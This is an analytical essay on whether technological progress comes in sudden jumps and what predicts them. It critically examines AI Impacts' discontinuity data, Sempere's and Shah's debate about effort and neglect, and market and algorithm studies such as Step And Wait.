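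Shah made a calculation about AI that shows the opposite effect. In the discussion of GPT-3, Shah had distinguished jumps in spending from jumps in technology. Another commenter objected that forecasters mostly assumed spending wouldn't jump, without checking whether anyone was secretly running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Shah replied that a five-year American project of that size would cost about $1 trillion, while the largest AI projects at the time cost about $100 million. This ten-thousandfold increase would still have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, because the computing power used to train the largest models was growing so fast.

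Those dollar figures are now old, but as with Concorde, even a huge gain equals only a few years of progress when the trend is fast.

### What a budget can show beforehand

Shah separated the two kinds of jump because a forecaster can model spending. For familiar technology, engineers know roughly what a given amount of money and material will produce, so anyone who learns of the plan can estimate the result before the work is finished. Discoveries can't be predicted this way. For example, no one could have worked out from the budgets of superconductor laboratories in 1986 that replacing lanthanum with yttrium would add 58 degrees to the record.

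The George Washington Bridge shows how accurate a warning from public plans can be. Ammann's 1924 design already had a main span of about 3,500 feet. Someone who read the plans in 1924 could have predicted the 1931 record almost exactly, while extending the old trend would have given a figure under 1,900 feet. The main doubt would have been whether the builders would finish.

Plans are less useful for predicting a jump when the people funding them keep them secret. The Paris Gun went from approval to use in little more than a year, during a war, and the French could not see its budget. Even a visible budget can mislead forecasters if nobody has tested the technology at the new scale. The funding for the 1865 Atlantic cable was publicly known, but the cable snapped.

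The warning may also be too small to notice if the gain is easy and cheap. In October 1957, the scientist Fritz Zwicky used explosive charges carried by a rocket to fire at least one centimetre-sized pellet into orbit around the sun. AI Impacts estimates that after one day it was more than 600 times as far from Earth as any earlier man-made object had been, a robust discontinuity of 35 years. Even with decades of hindsight, AI Impacts researchers didn't immediately think to look for pellets, and they say they could easily have missed them.

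Zwicky's pellets are a better example of low past effort than the *Great Eastern* or Djoser's pyramid. Rockets already existed, and sending a few grams further took a clever addition to one, not a vast increase in materials. For the ship and the pyramid, using so much more iron or stone was a large part of the achievement. A forecaster might have noticed those two projects from the resources going into them, but would have needed to know Zwicky's particular idea to foresee the pellets.

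### Inferring neglect from the jump

Many accounts of these cases are circular. An analyst sees a record stay low for a long time and then leap, concludes that nobody had been trying, and then cites the case as evidence that jumps happen where nobody is trying. But the record could also have stayed low because many people tried and failed.

The evidence is weakest for Djoser's pyramid, where there is no independent record of earlier effort. For the *Great Eastern*, the evidence suggests that people had already been trying to build larger ships, since the Royal Navy had been building bigger warships for two centuries. The ship's commercial failure came later, so it isn't evidence of how many shipowners had wanted a giant ship in the 1850s. The many earlier proposals to cross the Hudson show that people badly wanted a crossing, but not that they wanted a record span.

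Whether the Paris Gun fits the theory depends on the metric. Few people cared how high a shell went, but armies cared how far it went. Max had a range of about 47 km, so the Paris Gun increased range by about 2.7 times, slightly more than it increased height. The theory could still hold if armies wanted accurate, destructive fire at long range and hardly anyone wanted extreme range without it. That may be true, but it narrows the goal after the result is known, much as a defender of Christiano might redraw the boundaries of a field.

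Sempere heard of the *Great Eastern* in a Facebook group because it was surprising, and treats it only as proof that a determined individual can cause a discontinuity. A fair test of neglect would need evidence of effort from before each jump, such as budgets, failed attempts or prizes. Grace's explanation of the Paris Gun uses evidence beyond the altitude curve, namely the gun's poor accuracy and small payload. Those facts make it plausible that other armies had better uses for their money, but they don't show whether any had considered and rejected such a gun.

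## Which kinds of metric jumped, compared across many technologies

To tell whether neglect causes jumps, we also need to look at metrics that stayed smooth, since people may have neglected those just as often. The closest thing to such a comparison comes from AI Impacts, which sorted its 38 trends by what each one measures.

### Features and performance proxies

AI Impacts sorted the trends in two ways. Its researchers separated product metrics, which describe things people use, such as the height of buildings, from technical metrics, which describe basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of light. They also separated features from performance proxies, and set apart a few value proxies, which try to capture what an activity is worth after its costs, such as the real price of books. Three combinations cover 30 of the 38 trends:

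| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with any discontinuity | Trends with a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Product features jumped far more often than performance proxies, as we would expect if jumps come more easily in metrics that nobody is directly trying to improve. The pattern is much the same for jumps that were both large and robust. Ten of the 16 product features had such a jump, compared with two of the eight technical features and none of the six performance proxies. Ten events produced these jumps. Eight were in product features, and the other two, the atomic bomb and the 1987 superconductor, were in technical features.

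The low rate of jumps among technical features is a little surprising. The trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps, although Grace had expected a narrow, basic quantity to jump more often than a broad one that depends on many parts.

AI Impacts didn't report a significance test for the difference between 11 in 16 and 0 in 6, but the counts are enough to run one. Together the two groups contain 22 trends, of which 11 had a large jump. Fisher's exact test asks how often all six performance proxies would escape if those 11 jumps had fallen on the 22 trends at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n:

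C(16, 11) ÷ C(22, 11) = 4,368 ÷ 705,432 ≈ 0.006

The equally extreme result in the other direction, with all six performance proxies jumping, has the same probability, so the two-sided probability is about 0.012, or one in 80.

That is too favourable, because the test assumes that the 22 trends are independent. Matching the totals to the individual trends shows that the 11 product features with a large jump are four measures of structure height, three of transatlantic speed, two of ship size, one of bridge span and one of altitude. Both ship measures jumped because of the *Great Eastern*, and the pyramid of Djoser accounts for a jump in three of the four height measures. If we count each subject once, at most eight separate product features remain, five of them with a large jump. Comparing that with none of the six performance proxies gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, which would be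 higher if any of the proxies overlap too.

The result also depends on how the researchers labelled the metrics. The totals only add up if they counted the airspeed record as a performance proxy and the three Atlantic speeds as features. This is defensible, since passengers also want comfort, safety and a reasonable fare. But shipping lines competed over crossing times for decades, and it is hard to see why speed is closer to the purpose of an aircraft than to the purpose of an ocean crossing. Moving passenger speed alone into the performance proxies raises the two-sided p-value for the original 22 trends from 0.012 to 0.06. Moving all three Atlantic speeds raises it to 0.39, which is no evidence of a difference between the kinds of metric.

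The records also differ in length. The height data begin around 10,000 BC and the warship data in 1637, while the airspeed data cover only 1903 to 1976. A trend has more chances to jump in a longer record. Many of the old records were also rising so slowly that a tiny gain equalled centuries of progress at the earlier rate. In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, by about four metres, which counts as a discontinuity of 307 years.

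### Effort is still missing from the comparison

The bigger problem is that none of these categories measures effort, and Grace left open how effort affects jumps. The researchers guessed the effort behind some of the Atlantic records on a scale of one to five, but only for jumps, so they had no similar guesses for smooth trends to compare them with.

The type of metric is therefore only a proxy for how much effort goes into improving it, and sometimes a poor one. The temperature at which a material superconducts counts as a technical feature, yet by the end of 1986 laboratories on several continents were racing to raise it. Increasing the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day was almost the whole purpose of a cotton gin, but we can't infer from that how many people were trying to build a better one in 1790.

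A direct test would need estimates of earlier effort for the smooth trends as well as for those that jumped. Even rough estimates on a three-point scale would be better than inferring effort from the kind of metric. Without them, the table supports only the narrower claim that, in this collection, measures of size, height and Atlantic speed jumped much more than measures close to an activity's main purpose.

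### Smooth trends in contested fields

Particle accelerators are perhaps the best example of a contested metric improving smoothly. Physicists build them to collide particles at high energy, and energy is one of the main things they try to improve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity of ten years or more in particle energy, in the energy available in a collision, or in the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativistic effects apply to a moving particle. A single exponential curve fits each metric well enough.

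AI Impacts counts these as three trends, but they are only one piece of evidence because all three measures come from a single chart in a university lecture. The case also doesn't fit the categories very well. AI Impacts gives both particle energy and light intensity as examples of technical metrics, but a table sorted by effort would separate them. Accelerator builders have deliberately pursued energy for decades, whereas hardly anyone was trying to maximise light intensity when the argon flash appeared.

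Telecommunications is a less secure example than it first appears, because whether bandwidth multiplied by distance grew smoothly depends on the curve fitted to the data. If each earlier period grew exponentially, as the source of the data assumed, optical fibre arrived 27 years early, and the two or three advances after it may also count as discontinuities. AI Impacts removed these jumps by using a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. This curve fits the data well, but the project's rule was to use linear or exponential trends unless the data very clearly required something else, and AI Impacts notes that its researchers didn't usually search for better-fitting curves. They kept the exponential trend for the *Great Eastern*, although a hyperbola fitted the warships better. If analysts use more flexible curves for contested metrics than for neglected ones, contested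 metrics will look smoother even if their progress was no steadier.

In this case there is better evidence that the jump was small. The chart shows only the main types of system and leaves out the minor improvements between them. The best coaxial cable system of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second, with about a kilometre between the repeaters that boosted the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits a second, but its repeaters could be ten kilometres apart. Multiplying capacity by repeater spacing gives about 274 megabit-kilometres a second for coaxial cable and 450 for fibre, an improvement of about 1.6 times. At the 11% yearly growth of the coaxial period, that improvement would have taken roughly five years. AI Impacts warned in 2023 that its telecommunications page still contained errors, though it thought correcting them probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

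Transatlantic cable capacity had no discontinuity either, but it grew unevenly despite competition. It grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects the cause was the dot-com boom, when many companies built networks at once and ended up with far more fibre than they could sell. When rival investors respond to the same excitement, they can produce a burst and then a slump, even if each new cable is only a modest improvement on the last.

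Land speed is harder to classify. People build cars specifically to break the record, so the metric is clearly contested, though perhaps not by many teams. Splitting the record into shorter trends gives only modest discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* attributes all four to jet-propelled cars, although the first jet car to take the record did not produce a discontinuity. The rate of progress changed much more sharply, with the yearly gain rising from 1.8 mph to 164 mph in 1964.

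This makes it hard to count land speed as evidence for smooth progress under competition. The metric counts as smooth if a single straight line is fitted to the whole record, but a forecaster in 1963 who extended the recent trend would have been badly wrong within two years. The airspeed record, which was also contested, poses a similar problem. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised it by 310 mph. The jump was robust, though it equaled only 19 years of progress at the earlier pace of 16 mph a year, and the pace then rose to 129 mph a year. Among the contested metrics in this collection, hundred-year leaps were rarer than sudden changes of pace.

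### Changes of pace and irregular trends

Earlier progress may predict discontinuities better than the type of metric does. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change, and land speed is presumably the exception. Across all 38 trends, 20 had a discontinuity. If the two were unrelated, about eight of the 15 would have had a discontinuity at any point in their history, and fewer would have had one at the same time as a sharp change in growth rate.

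Part of this link comes from the method. If the pace of progress multiplies by k, and the first result at the new pace arrives y years after the last one at the old pace, then:

discontinuity = (k − 1) × y

A technology that speeds up eightfold will therefore show a ten-year discontinuity if its next record comes 17 months after the last. This can happen without a sudden leap, when data points are sparse enough for fast progress to accumulate between them. This doesn't explain every case, since the Fairey Delta 2 added 310 mph in a single record, but it means that 14 out of 15 overstates the connection between true leaps and faster growth.

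The link is also little help in predicting the leap itself, because the two happen at the same time. At most, it can help predict further fast progress afterwards.

Irregular trends also jumped more often. Grace counted ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had a discontinuity. About half of the 20 trends that looked consistently linear or consistently exponential had one. Another seven trends had too little data to determine a shape, and none of them had a discontinuity.

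Irregularity in the past trend looks more promising as a warning sign, since anyone can check for it by plotting the data. However, the researchers judged the trend's shape again at each new point, so a jump could have made a linear trend look exponential afterwards. An irregular history also makes forecasts less accurate, and larger errors in both directions will produce more discontinuities even if the technology is no more prone to leaps. To find out whether irregularity predicts jumps, an analyst would have to classify each trend from its first half alone and then count the jumps in the second.

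Grace also noted that discontinuities were more common after 1800, in the size of objects and in Atlantic travel, and, not very seriously, where Isambard Kingdom Brunel was involved. With only 38 trends and so many ways to divide them, some strong-looking patterns will appear by chance. The contrast between features and performance proxies deserves more weight than the Brunel pattern because there was an argument for it independent of the data, but it came from the same search through the trends.

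### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked likely to jump. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. The list includes condoms, hearing aids, roller coasters and the portable gas stove. It also includes perpetual motion machines, which Sempere marked as having no discontinuity.

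After reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. Eleven of the definite discontinuities and one possible one, the transistor, were big, which makes 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24%. Sempere guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust, or 8% of the sample. AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32% of its trends. If Sempere's guess is about right, AI Impacts made jumps seem about four times as common as they are by looking for trends likely to have them.

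The guess has some support. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation noted that it covered eight of the technologies Sempere rated. Sempere rated seven of these as big discontinuities and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found three of the eight to be discontinuous, all large and robust. With so few cases, the share of Sempere's big discontinuities that would pass a test against measured data is very uncertain, but it seems that most would not.

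Sempere argued that requiring measured data leaves out real jumps for which no good records survive. Dropping that requirement is reasonable for estimating how common jumps are, but it makes the sample less useful for finding out what predicts them, because a category such as "aviation" contains dozens of metrics, some contested and some ignored. Whether aviation jumped with the Wright brothers depends on whether we mean the ability to fly at all, top speed or the cost of moving a passenger.

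The same commenter suggested that broad fields might show more jumps because they contain more parts that could jump. Sempere then labelled each technology in the sample as broad or narrow. Big discontinuities were equally common in both groups (24%), while medium ones were more common in broad fields (29% against 10%). These results don't support the idea that broad fields are smoother because their parts average out. But Sempere assigned the labels by intuition, after deciding which technologies had jumped.

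### Reading the twelve big jumps for effort

Sempere's results were a challenge to Rohin Shah, who had argued that jumps become less likely as people put more effort into a technology, because they will already have found the easy gains. Shah went through the twelve big discontinuities one at a time to see whether they contradicted this, after warning that he knew very little about most of the fields and hadn't read the Wikipedia pages for most of them. His responses fall into five groups:

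| Shah's assessment | Technologies |
|---|---|
| A capability appeared for the first time, so there was no earlier trend | Aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight, polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA) |
| Few people were trying to improve the metric | Printing, speed of car production, amount of petroleum used |
| More effort simply produced more progress | Radar |
| Probably not a discontinuity | Transistors, radio |
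| Perhaps a real counterexample | Rockets, aluminium |

Petroleum use rises sharply whenever petroleum replaces a worse fuel, but nobody was trying to maximise petroleum use itself. Shah suggested looking instead at something people wanted, such as the ability to heat a home. Like defining a field by its goal, this directs attention to metrics that should be smooth.

But only the second group concerns low effort. Shah acknowledged that nuclear weapons and spaceflight took a huge amount of work, and set them aside because each was a new capability that depended on new physics. Nuclear weapons, at least, broke an earlier trend, since explosive power per kilogram had about a thousand years of history in 1945 and armies certainly cared about it. Treating fission as an exception weakens the rule about effort to the claim that metrics people compete hard to improve don't jump unless someone finds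 new physics. That may be true, but it can't reassure anyone who is worried about an unforeseen mechanism.

Radar shows another way this reading protects the theory from counterexamples. Sempere rated it a big discontinuity because wartime governments paid for many parallel projects and progress was extremely fast. Shah answered that the theory predicts more progress from more effort. The theory is therefore consistent with a jump that follows slow work on a neglected metric, and also with a jump produced by many well-funded teams, provided that the funding had recently risen. It still rules out a large jump in a metric that has had heavy and steady effort for a long time.

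The rule is still a real prediction, and Shah did not explain away every case. Sempere credited a new kind of nozzle with raising rocket efficiency from 2% to 64%. Shah thought this sounded like a relevant discontinuity and that people had plausibly cared about it quite a lot, but wanted to see the numbers. Shah thought the steep fall in aluminium's price after chemists developed two new processes in the 1880s was probably a relevant discontinuity too. The rule would fail if someone showed that many capable groups had been working steadily on either problem for decades.

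Nobody in the discussion checked. The reading ended with two possible failures out of twelve, and there was no agreed standard for how much effort would have turned them into actual failures.

The rule also matters for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Shah led, assumes that AI capability will not make large, discontinuous jumps "given continuous inputs in the form of computation and R&D effort". That condition excludes cases like radar, where the input jumped first, but does not settle whether rockets and aluminium are also excluded.

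### The printing press

Shah's argument about printing is the most detailed, and it shows how hard it is to establish afterwards that little effort was going into improving a technology. When Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in the mid-fifteenth century, Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year. Shah estimated that this took about 25,000 person-years of labour, or half a year per manuscript. He accepted that printing was a real discontinuity and thought it happened partly because far fewer people were presumably trying to improve the process than were copying books. He compared this with translation, where spending on machine translation research was tiny compared with the size of the market.

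The estimate measures how many people would have benefited from a better process, but not how many were looking for one. If only 1% of the copying labour had gone into improvements, that would have been 250 person-years every year, a large research effort for the fifteenth century. The true figure may well have been close to zero, and it can't be inferred from the number of scribes.

There are signs that people were already improving book production before Gutenberg. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* mentions the pecia system, a more efficient way of organising hand copying, and the spread of paper in place of parchment. Europeans were already printing from carved wooden blocks by the fourteenth century. Gutenberg's main advance was a hand mould for casting metal letters quickly, so printers no longer had to carve them. A commenter on Sempere's post added that water-powered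 mills had made paper cheap, which made printing a much bigger industry even before Gutenberg.

We don't know how large the jump was either. The natural metric would be pages produced per worker per hour, but AI Impacts couldn't find that data, so it used two substitutes.

The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. Against the earlier trend, production was 180 years ahead in 1500 and another 138 in 1550. But each figure covers the previous hundred years, so the one for 1500 mixes decades of hand copying with decades of printing. Production was also 161 years ahead in 900 and 134 years ahead in 1200, when there was no comparable invention. Historians attribute most of the variation in medieval output to the numbers of monasteries and universities and the growth of towns, which have little to do with copying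 speed.

The real price of books in England fell sharply after the printing press arrived. It had also fallen sharply about a century earlier, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment. The later fall is a discontinuity if the trend starts after the earlier one, but may not be if the trend includes both. The data before 1450 come from 32 price quotations for manuscripts of varying size and quality.

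Estimates of the productivity gain differ just as widely. One author calculates that printing cut the labour cost of a book by a factor of about 341. Another estimate compares wages with the price of a standard book and finds a twentyfold improvement over the first two centuries. If the first estimate is right, the productivity of the process itself almost certainly jumped, but nobody can say how many years of earlier progress the jump equalled without knowing the earlier rate of improvement.

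Printing was probably a sharp break in how quickly people could make books, and it may have come from a neglected process. But it is a weak test of the theory, because Shah inferred the neglect from the size of the market, and the earlier improvements suggest, if anything, that the process was not neglected.

### How the choice of cases distorts the comparison

Suppose there are 100 features and 100 performance proxies, and ten of each have jumped. A giant ship or a very tall tower is easy to notice, so people suggest eight of the ten features that jumped and only four of the 90 that didn't. Jumps in performance are harder to see, so people suggest only two of the ten performance proxies that jumped, along with eight that didn't jump but are associated with famous inventions. A researcher who studies every suggestion will find jumps in eight of 12 features (67%) and two of ten performance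 proxies (20%), although the true rate is 10% for both.

Grace pointed out this possibility in a note to the results. Choosing cases likely to contain jumps can create or hide a difference between types of metric, as well as make jumps look common, and no significance test on the selected cases will correct this. Grace also noted that product features are relatively easy to measure, so the researchers were more inclined to study them and better able to find jumps in them. The three value proxies showed no discontinuities, but they were particularly hard to measure, so AI Impacts may have missed some.

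One of the project's rules, however, probably made the link between neglect and jumps look weaker. AI Impacts deliberately left out metrics that were very far from anyone's concern, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it expected them to jump for uninteresting reasons. These are the most neglected metrics, but including them would mostly have added cases that nobody doubts.

Missing data cause a different kind of error. If a technology improves quickly and steadily but only a few of its products are recorded, the gaps between them will look like jumps. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) describes this problem in the older academic literature on discontinuities. It reports that no known results demonstrated statistically reliable jumps in performance, because the well-known examples came from fast-improving fields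 where many data points were probably missing. AI Impacts' cotton data seem to have this problem. Two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, and Grace suspected that they belonged to a run of steady improvements that nobody recorded. Neglected technologies probably leave worse records than contested ones, so this error too could make neglect look like a cause of jumps.

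Another problem is that Shah classified causes after the outcome was known, and only for the twelve technologies that had jumped, not the 18 that Sempere thought had stayed smooth. Suppose he had found low effort behind ten of the twelve. If four in five of all historical technologies also had low effort, we would expect to find it in nine or ten of any twelve, so his result would not be evidence that low effort matters. To learn whether it does, someone would also have to find out how many people were trying to improve smooth technologies such as hearing aids and gas stoves.

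The person estimating effort should not know which technologies jumped. Someone who knows that a metric jumped will look for signs that earlier workers had missed something, and will usually find them. To avoid this, one person could estimate effort from documents written before a cut-off date while another measures the trend. Researchers could also record the predictors first and wait for the outcomes.

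M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, came close to the second design by using old catalogues. They collected about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors. For properties such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the top 1% of products on offer reached each year, so that a single outlier could not set the record. They counted an advance whenever this level improved by more than about 26% between observations.

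Among 29 properties studied in detail, 78% of the episodes of rapid advance lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. The 79% is partly a result of how the periods were chosen, because each had to begin with a big gain, while the next two years could bring any gain or none.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then extended the analysis to 204 properties and tested forecasts on later years that were not used to fit the models. Some models used only the property's past record. Others also used twenty facts about the products on sale, including how many manufacturers were competing and how the range of products was changing, but their forecasts were no better.

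This is a fairer test of prediction than any study of famous cases, because the predictors came before the outcomes and nobody chose the properties because they seemed likely to jump. But a 26% gain in a component is far smaller than a century of progress, and all of these products come from commercial markets with some competition. The number of manufacturers is also a poor measure of how much money or labour went into a particular property. A metric as neglected as the height of an artillery shell would never have appeared in the catalogues.

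## Competitors and the size of steps in market and algorithm data

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found that technologies with more competitors improve in smaller steps, as we would expect if competition smooths progress. But it also found that these technologies go longer between steps, which does not follow from the competition argument.

### The Step And Wait model

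Sood and colleagues studied 25 technologies, from the galvanic cell of 1780 to a type of display introduced in 2004. In each market, they chose the measure on which the technologies mainly competed and recorded the best performance of any commercial product up to 2009. They had data for 804 of the 901 technology-years in their original sample. Averaging their estimates for the technologies in each market gives:

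| Market | Measure | Technologies | New performance ÷ old, average step | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External lighting | Lumens per watt | 5 | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| Desktop memory | Bytes per square inch | 5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Display monitors | Pixels per square inch | 5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Desktop printers | Dots per square inch | 4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Data transfer | Megabits per second | 3 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
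| Car batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

All six measures are contested, so the data let us compare crowded markets with less crowded ones, but not contested measures with neglected ones.

The model, called Step And Wait, treats performance as level until a better product appears. Any improvement counts as a step, however small. The model measures steps in natural logarithms, so a doubling is a step of 0.69. Its two main equations give the expected size of a step and the expected wait for the next one:

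expected step = M × a × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

expected wait = K × c × exp(d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …)

M and K are the same for every technology, while a and c reflect the usual size of each technology's steps and waits. The x terms are covariates, such as the number of competitors, and the b and d coefficients measure the strength of their effects. Each equation also has a term that lets steps depend on waits, or waits on steps. Actual steps and waits vary around their expected values according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities.

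These are the estimated coefficients, with t-values in brackets. A t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values between about −2 and 2 as indistinguishable from no effect.

| Covariate | Effect on step size | Effect on wait |
|---|---|---|
| Later year of introduction | 0.19 (39.7) | −0.12 (−247.3) |
| Later entry into the market | −0.31 (−8.0) | −0.05 (−1.3) |
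| More competing technologies | −0.11 (−3.0) | 0.42 (12.4) |
| More earlier steps | −0.01 (−1.3) | −0.06 (−6.4) |
| Longer average earlier wait | 0.08 (3.4) | −0.003 (−0.1) |

The paper's abstract reports that later entrants and technologies with many earlier steps have both smaller steps and shorter waits. The coefficients clearly show smaller steps only for later entrants, and shorter waits only for technologies with many earlier steps. The evidence is stronger for the claim that technologies with long average waits keep taking large steps.

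Some of the t-values are implausibly large. Each technology has only one year of introduction, so a t-value of −247 would require the 25 waits to follow the 25 dates almost perfectly. They don't follow them that closely, since LCD screens, introduced in 1967, have an estimated wait of 3.3 years, and optical storage, introduced in 1982, has one of 10.8 years. The standard errors are therefore probably too small. This affects the competition result too, because technologies in the same market face much the same competition and tend to have similar steps and waits. The data may contain little more than six independent cases.

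### Competing technologies, not competing firms

The covariate counts competing technologies, which the abstract calls "competitors". The monitor market has five (cathode-ray tubes, LCDs, plasma panels, OLEDs and a projection technology called LCOS), however many companies sell each one. The result is therefore not a direct test of whether having more firms or research groups makes steps smaller.

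Sood and colleagues considered two opposing theories. One was that competition spurs breakthroughs, because each technology's supporters work harder when they have rivals. The other was that a market has limited money, researchers and laboratories in the short run, so each extra technology leaves less for the others. The coefficients fit the second theory better, but the data do not include research spending, so nobody can use them to check whether resources were spread more thinly.

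A division of resources would also explain why the waits between steps conflict with the argument for smooth progress. If competitors quickly filled in the intermediate versions of a product, steps would become smaller and more frequent. Here they became smaller but less frequent, so progress slowed.

The model also tracks each technology separately, but a buyer may only care about the best monitor of any kind. LCDs first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead permanently in 2001. The best resolution on the market could therefore improve more often than either technology did. Christiano's argument is about the best way of achieving a goal, so the market-wide record would be a fairer test of it.

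### An example from magnetic storage

Magnetic storage has an estimated average step of 0.35 and an average wait of 1.25 years. A step of 0.35 increases storage density by 42%, since e^0.35 ≈ 1.42. Dividing the step by the wait gives a growth rate of 0.28 a year, so density doubles about every two and a half years.

If the covariate is a plain count of competing technologies, one more multiplies the expected step by e^(−0.11), or 0.90, and the expected wait by e^0.42, or 1.52. With one more competitor, the average step in magnetic storage would fall to 0.31, the wait would rise to 1.9 years, and density would take about 4.2 years to double.

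Those percentages depend on the units of the covariates, which Sood and colleagues do not state. They must have rescaled the year of introduction, because if the coefficient of 0.19 applied to each calendar year, a technology introduced a century later would take steps more than 100 million times as large on the log scale. They may also have rescaled the number of competing technologies. But if both equations use the same scale, longer waits account for about four-fifths of the slowdown whatever the units.

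The result looks different again when we measure jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a step is p times the average and follows a wait q times the average. At the average growth rate, the step is worth p average waits of progress, so:

discontinuity = (p − q) × average wait

The average step size cancels out when discontinuities are measured in years. In this model, competition changes the average step and the average wait, but not how widely individual steps and waits vary around those averages. More competing technologies therefore lead to larger discontinuities in years, because the waits are longer, even though the steps are smaller.

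For example, a magnetic storage step three times the usual size would nearly triple density, but if it came after an average wait, it would be only two and a half years early. Incandescent lamps have an average step of 0.11 and an average wait of almost 20 years. A step three times the usual size would improve their efficiency by only 39% but come about 39 years early.

Most steps in these markets are tiny compared with the great historical jumps. Magnetic storage would have had to improve by a factor of about two trillion in one step to be a century ahead of its trend after an average wait. According to *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, researchers in 1998 defined a discontinuous innovation as one with the potential for a five- to tenfold improvement in performance, among other gains. Only the three data transfer technologies have average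 steps that large. The competition result therefore comes almost entirely from ordinary product improvements and may not apply to events like the first nuclear weapon.

### Which came first, the competitors or the slow progress?

Companies choose which technologies to develop, and past progress affects their choice. A link between competition and step size may therefore reflect the effect of progress on competition.

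A reviewer suggested to Sood and colleagues that easy progress may attract entrants. Crowded markets would then tend to have short waits, but in the data they tend to have long ones. If this effect is real, the data understate how much competition slows progress.

Many small, profitable improvements might also attract competitors. That would explain the smaller steps but not the longer waits, since such improvements should arrive often.

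A third possibility, which fits both results, is that new technologies enter a market because progress has slowed. When an established technology approaches its limits, its steps become small and rare, and companies look for alternatives. Lighting has as many technologies as any market in the sample and by far the longest waits, but the averages do not show whether the alternatives appeared before or after progress slowed.

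The model only partly accounts for timing. It predicts each wait from the number of competing technologies at the start of that wait, so the competitors come first. But a technology that was already stalling when they arrived would probably continue to stall, and this could appear in the model as an effect of competition. Age is also hard to separate from competition, because new technologies accumulate in a market as older ones mature and the model has no direct measure of a technology's age. The number of earlier steps is at best a rough substitute.

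Better evidence would come from experiments, or from cases where competitors entered for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress, such as a patent expiring.

For forecasting, the cause matters less than whether the number of competitors improves predictions. Sood and colleagues tested this by withholding the last five years of data for each technology. Their full model had a median error of 0.13 on the log scale, compared with 0.20 without covariates and 0.24 for a forecast of no change. As a percentage of the performance level, however, the full model did worst, with an error of 7%, compared with 5% without covariates and 6% for the no-change forecast.

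### Counting manufacturers and attempts

The newer catalogue study by M'Hamdi and Jeong does count firms. One of its twenty added predictors is the effective number of manufacturers among the top tenth of products, calculated as:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared market shares)

Here, a manufacturer's share is its share of the products listed, not of sales. Four manufacturers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% of the products and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 1.9.

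M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it ranked a year with a substantial advance above a year without one. Adding the twenty predictors lowered the score by about 4 percentage points on average, and the score fell in 15 of the 19 years tested. The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 20–30% chance of an advance, one followed only 11% of the time.

This suggests that we should not expect to predict the next jump from a simple count of companies. The number of manufacturers may still matter, because the researchers added all twenty predictors together, had only 262 advances to test them on, and predicted whether an advance would happen, not how large it would be.

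Another way to measure competition is to count attempts. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures and AI benchmarks. Despite the many attempts, records in every domain came in bursts separated by long gaps.

Records accumulated faster than the roughly 14 per million attempts that independent draws would produce, but more slowly than if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which innovators sometimes start from scratch and otherwise improve one component of the best existing solution at a time. After n attempts, the number of records is roughly proportional to n/ln n.

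In that model, doubling the number of attempts each year nearly doubles the number of records, so more competitors should shorten the waits if they add attempts. This is compatible with the apparently conflicting Step And Wait result if existing researchers mostly split up to work on the new technologies, which would make the number of competing technologies a poor measure of total effort.

Yin and Wang also found that the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took. Forecasters could use this, because they can see how long a technology has stalled. M'Hamdi and Jeong found weaker evidence of the same pattern in electronic components, where the chance of an advance fell with time since the last one. But the pattern was no stronger than chance when they compared it with data shuffled within eight-year blocks. Long stalls in components may therefore simply come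 from periods when progress was slow in general. Neither result helps predict how large the next step will be.

### Large, infrequent steps in algorithms

Algorithms offer a cleaner measure of progress than commercial products, because researchers can often prove how many operations a method needs. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted them into 113 families, each containing methods that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of operations grows with input size.

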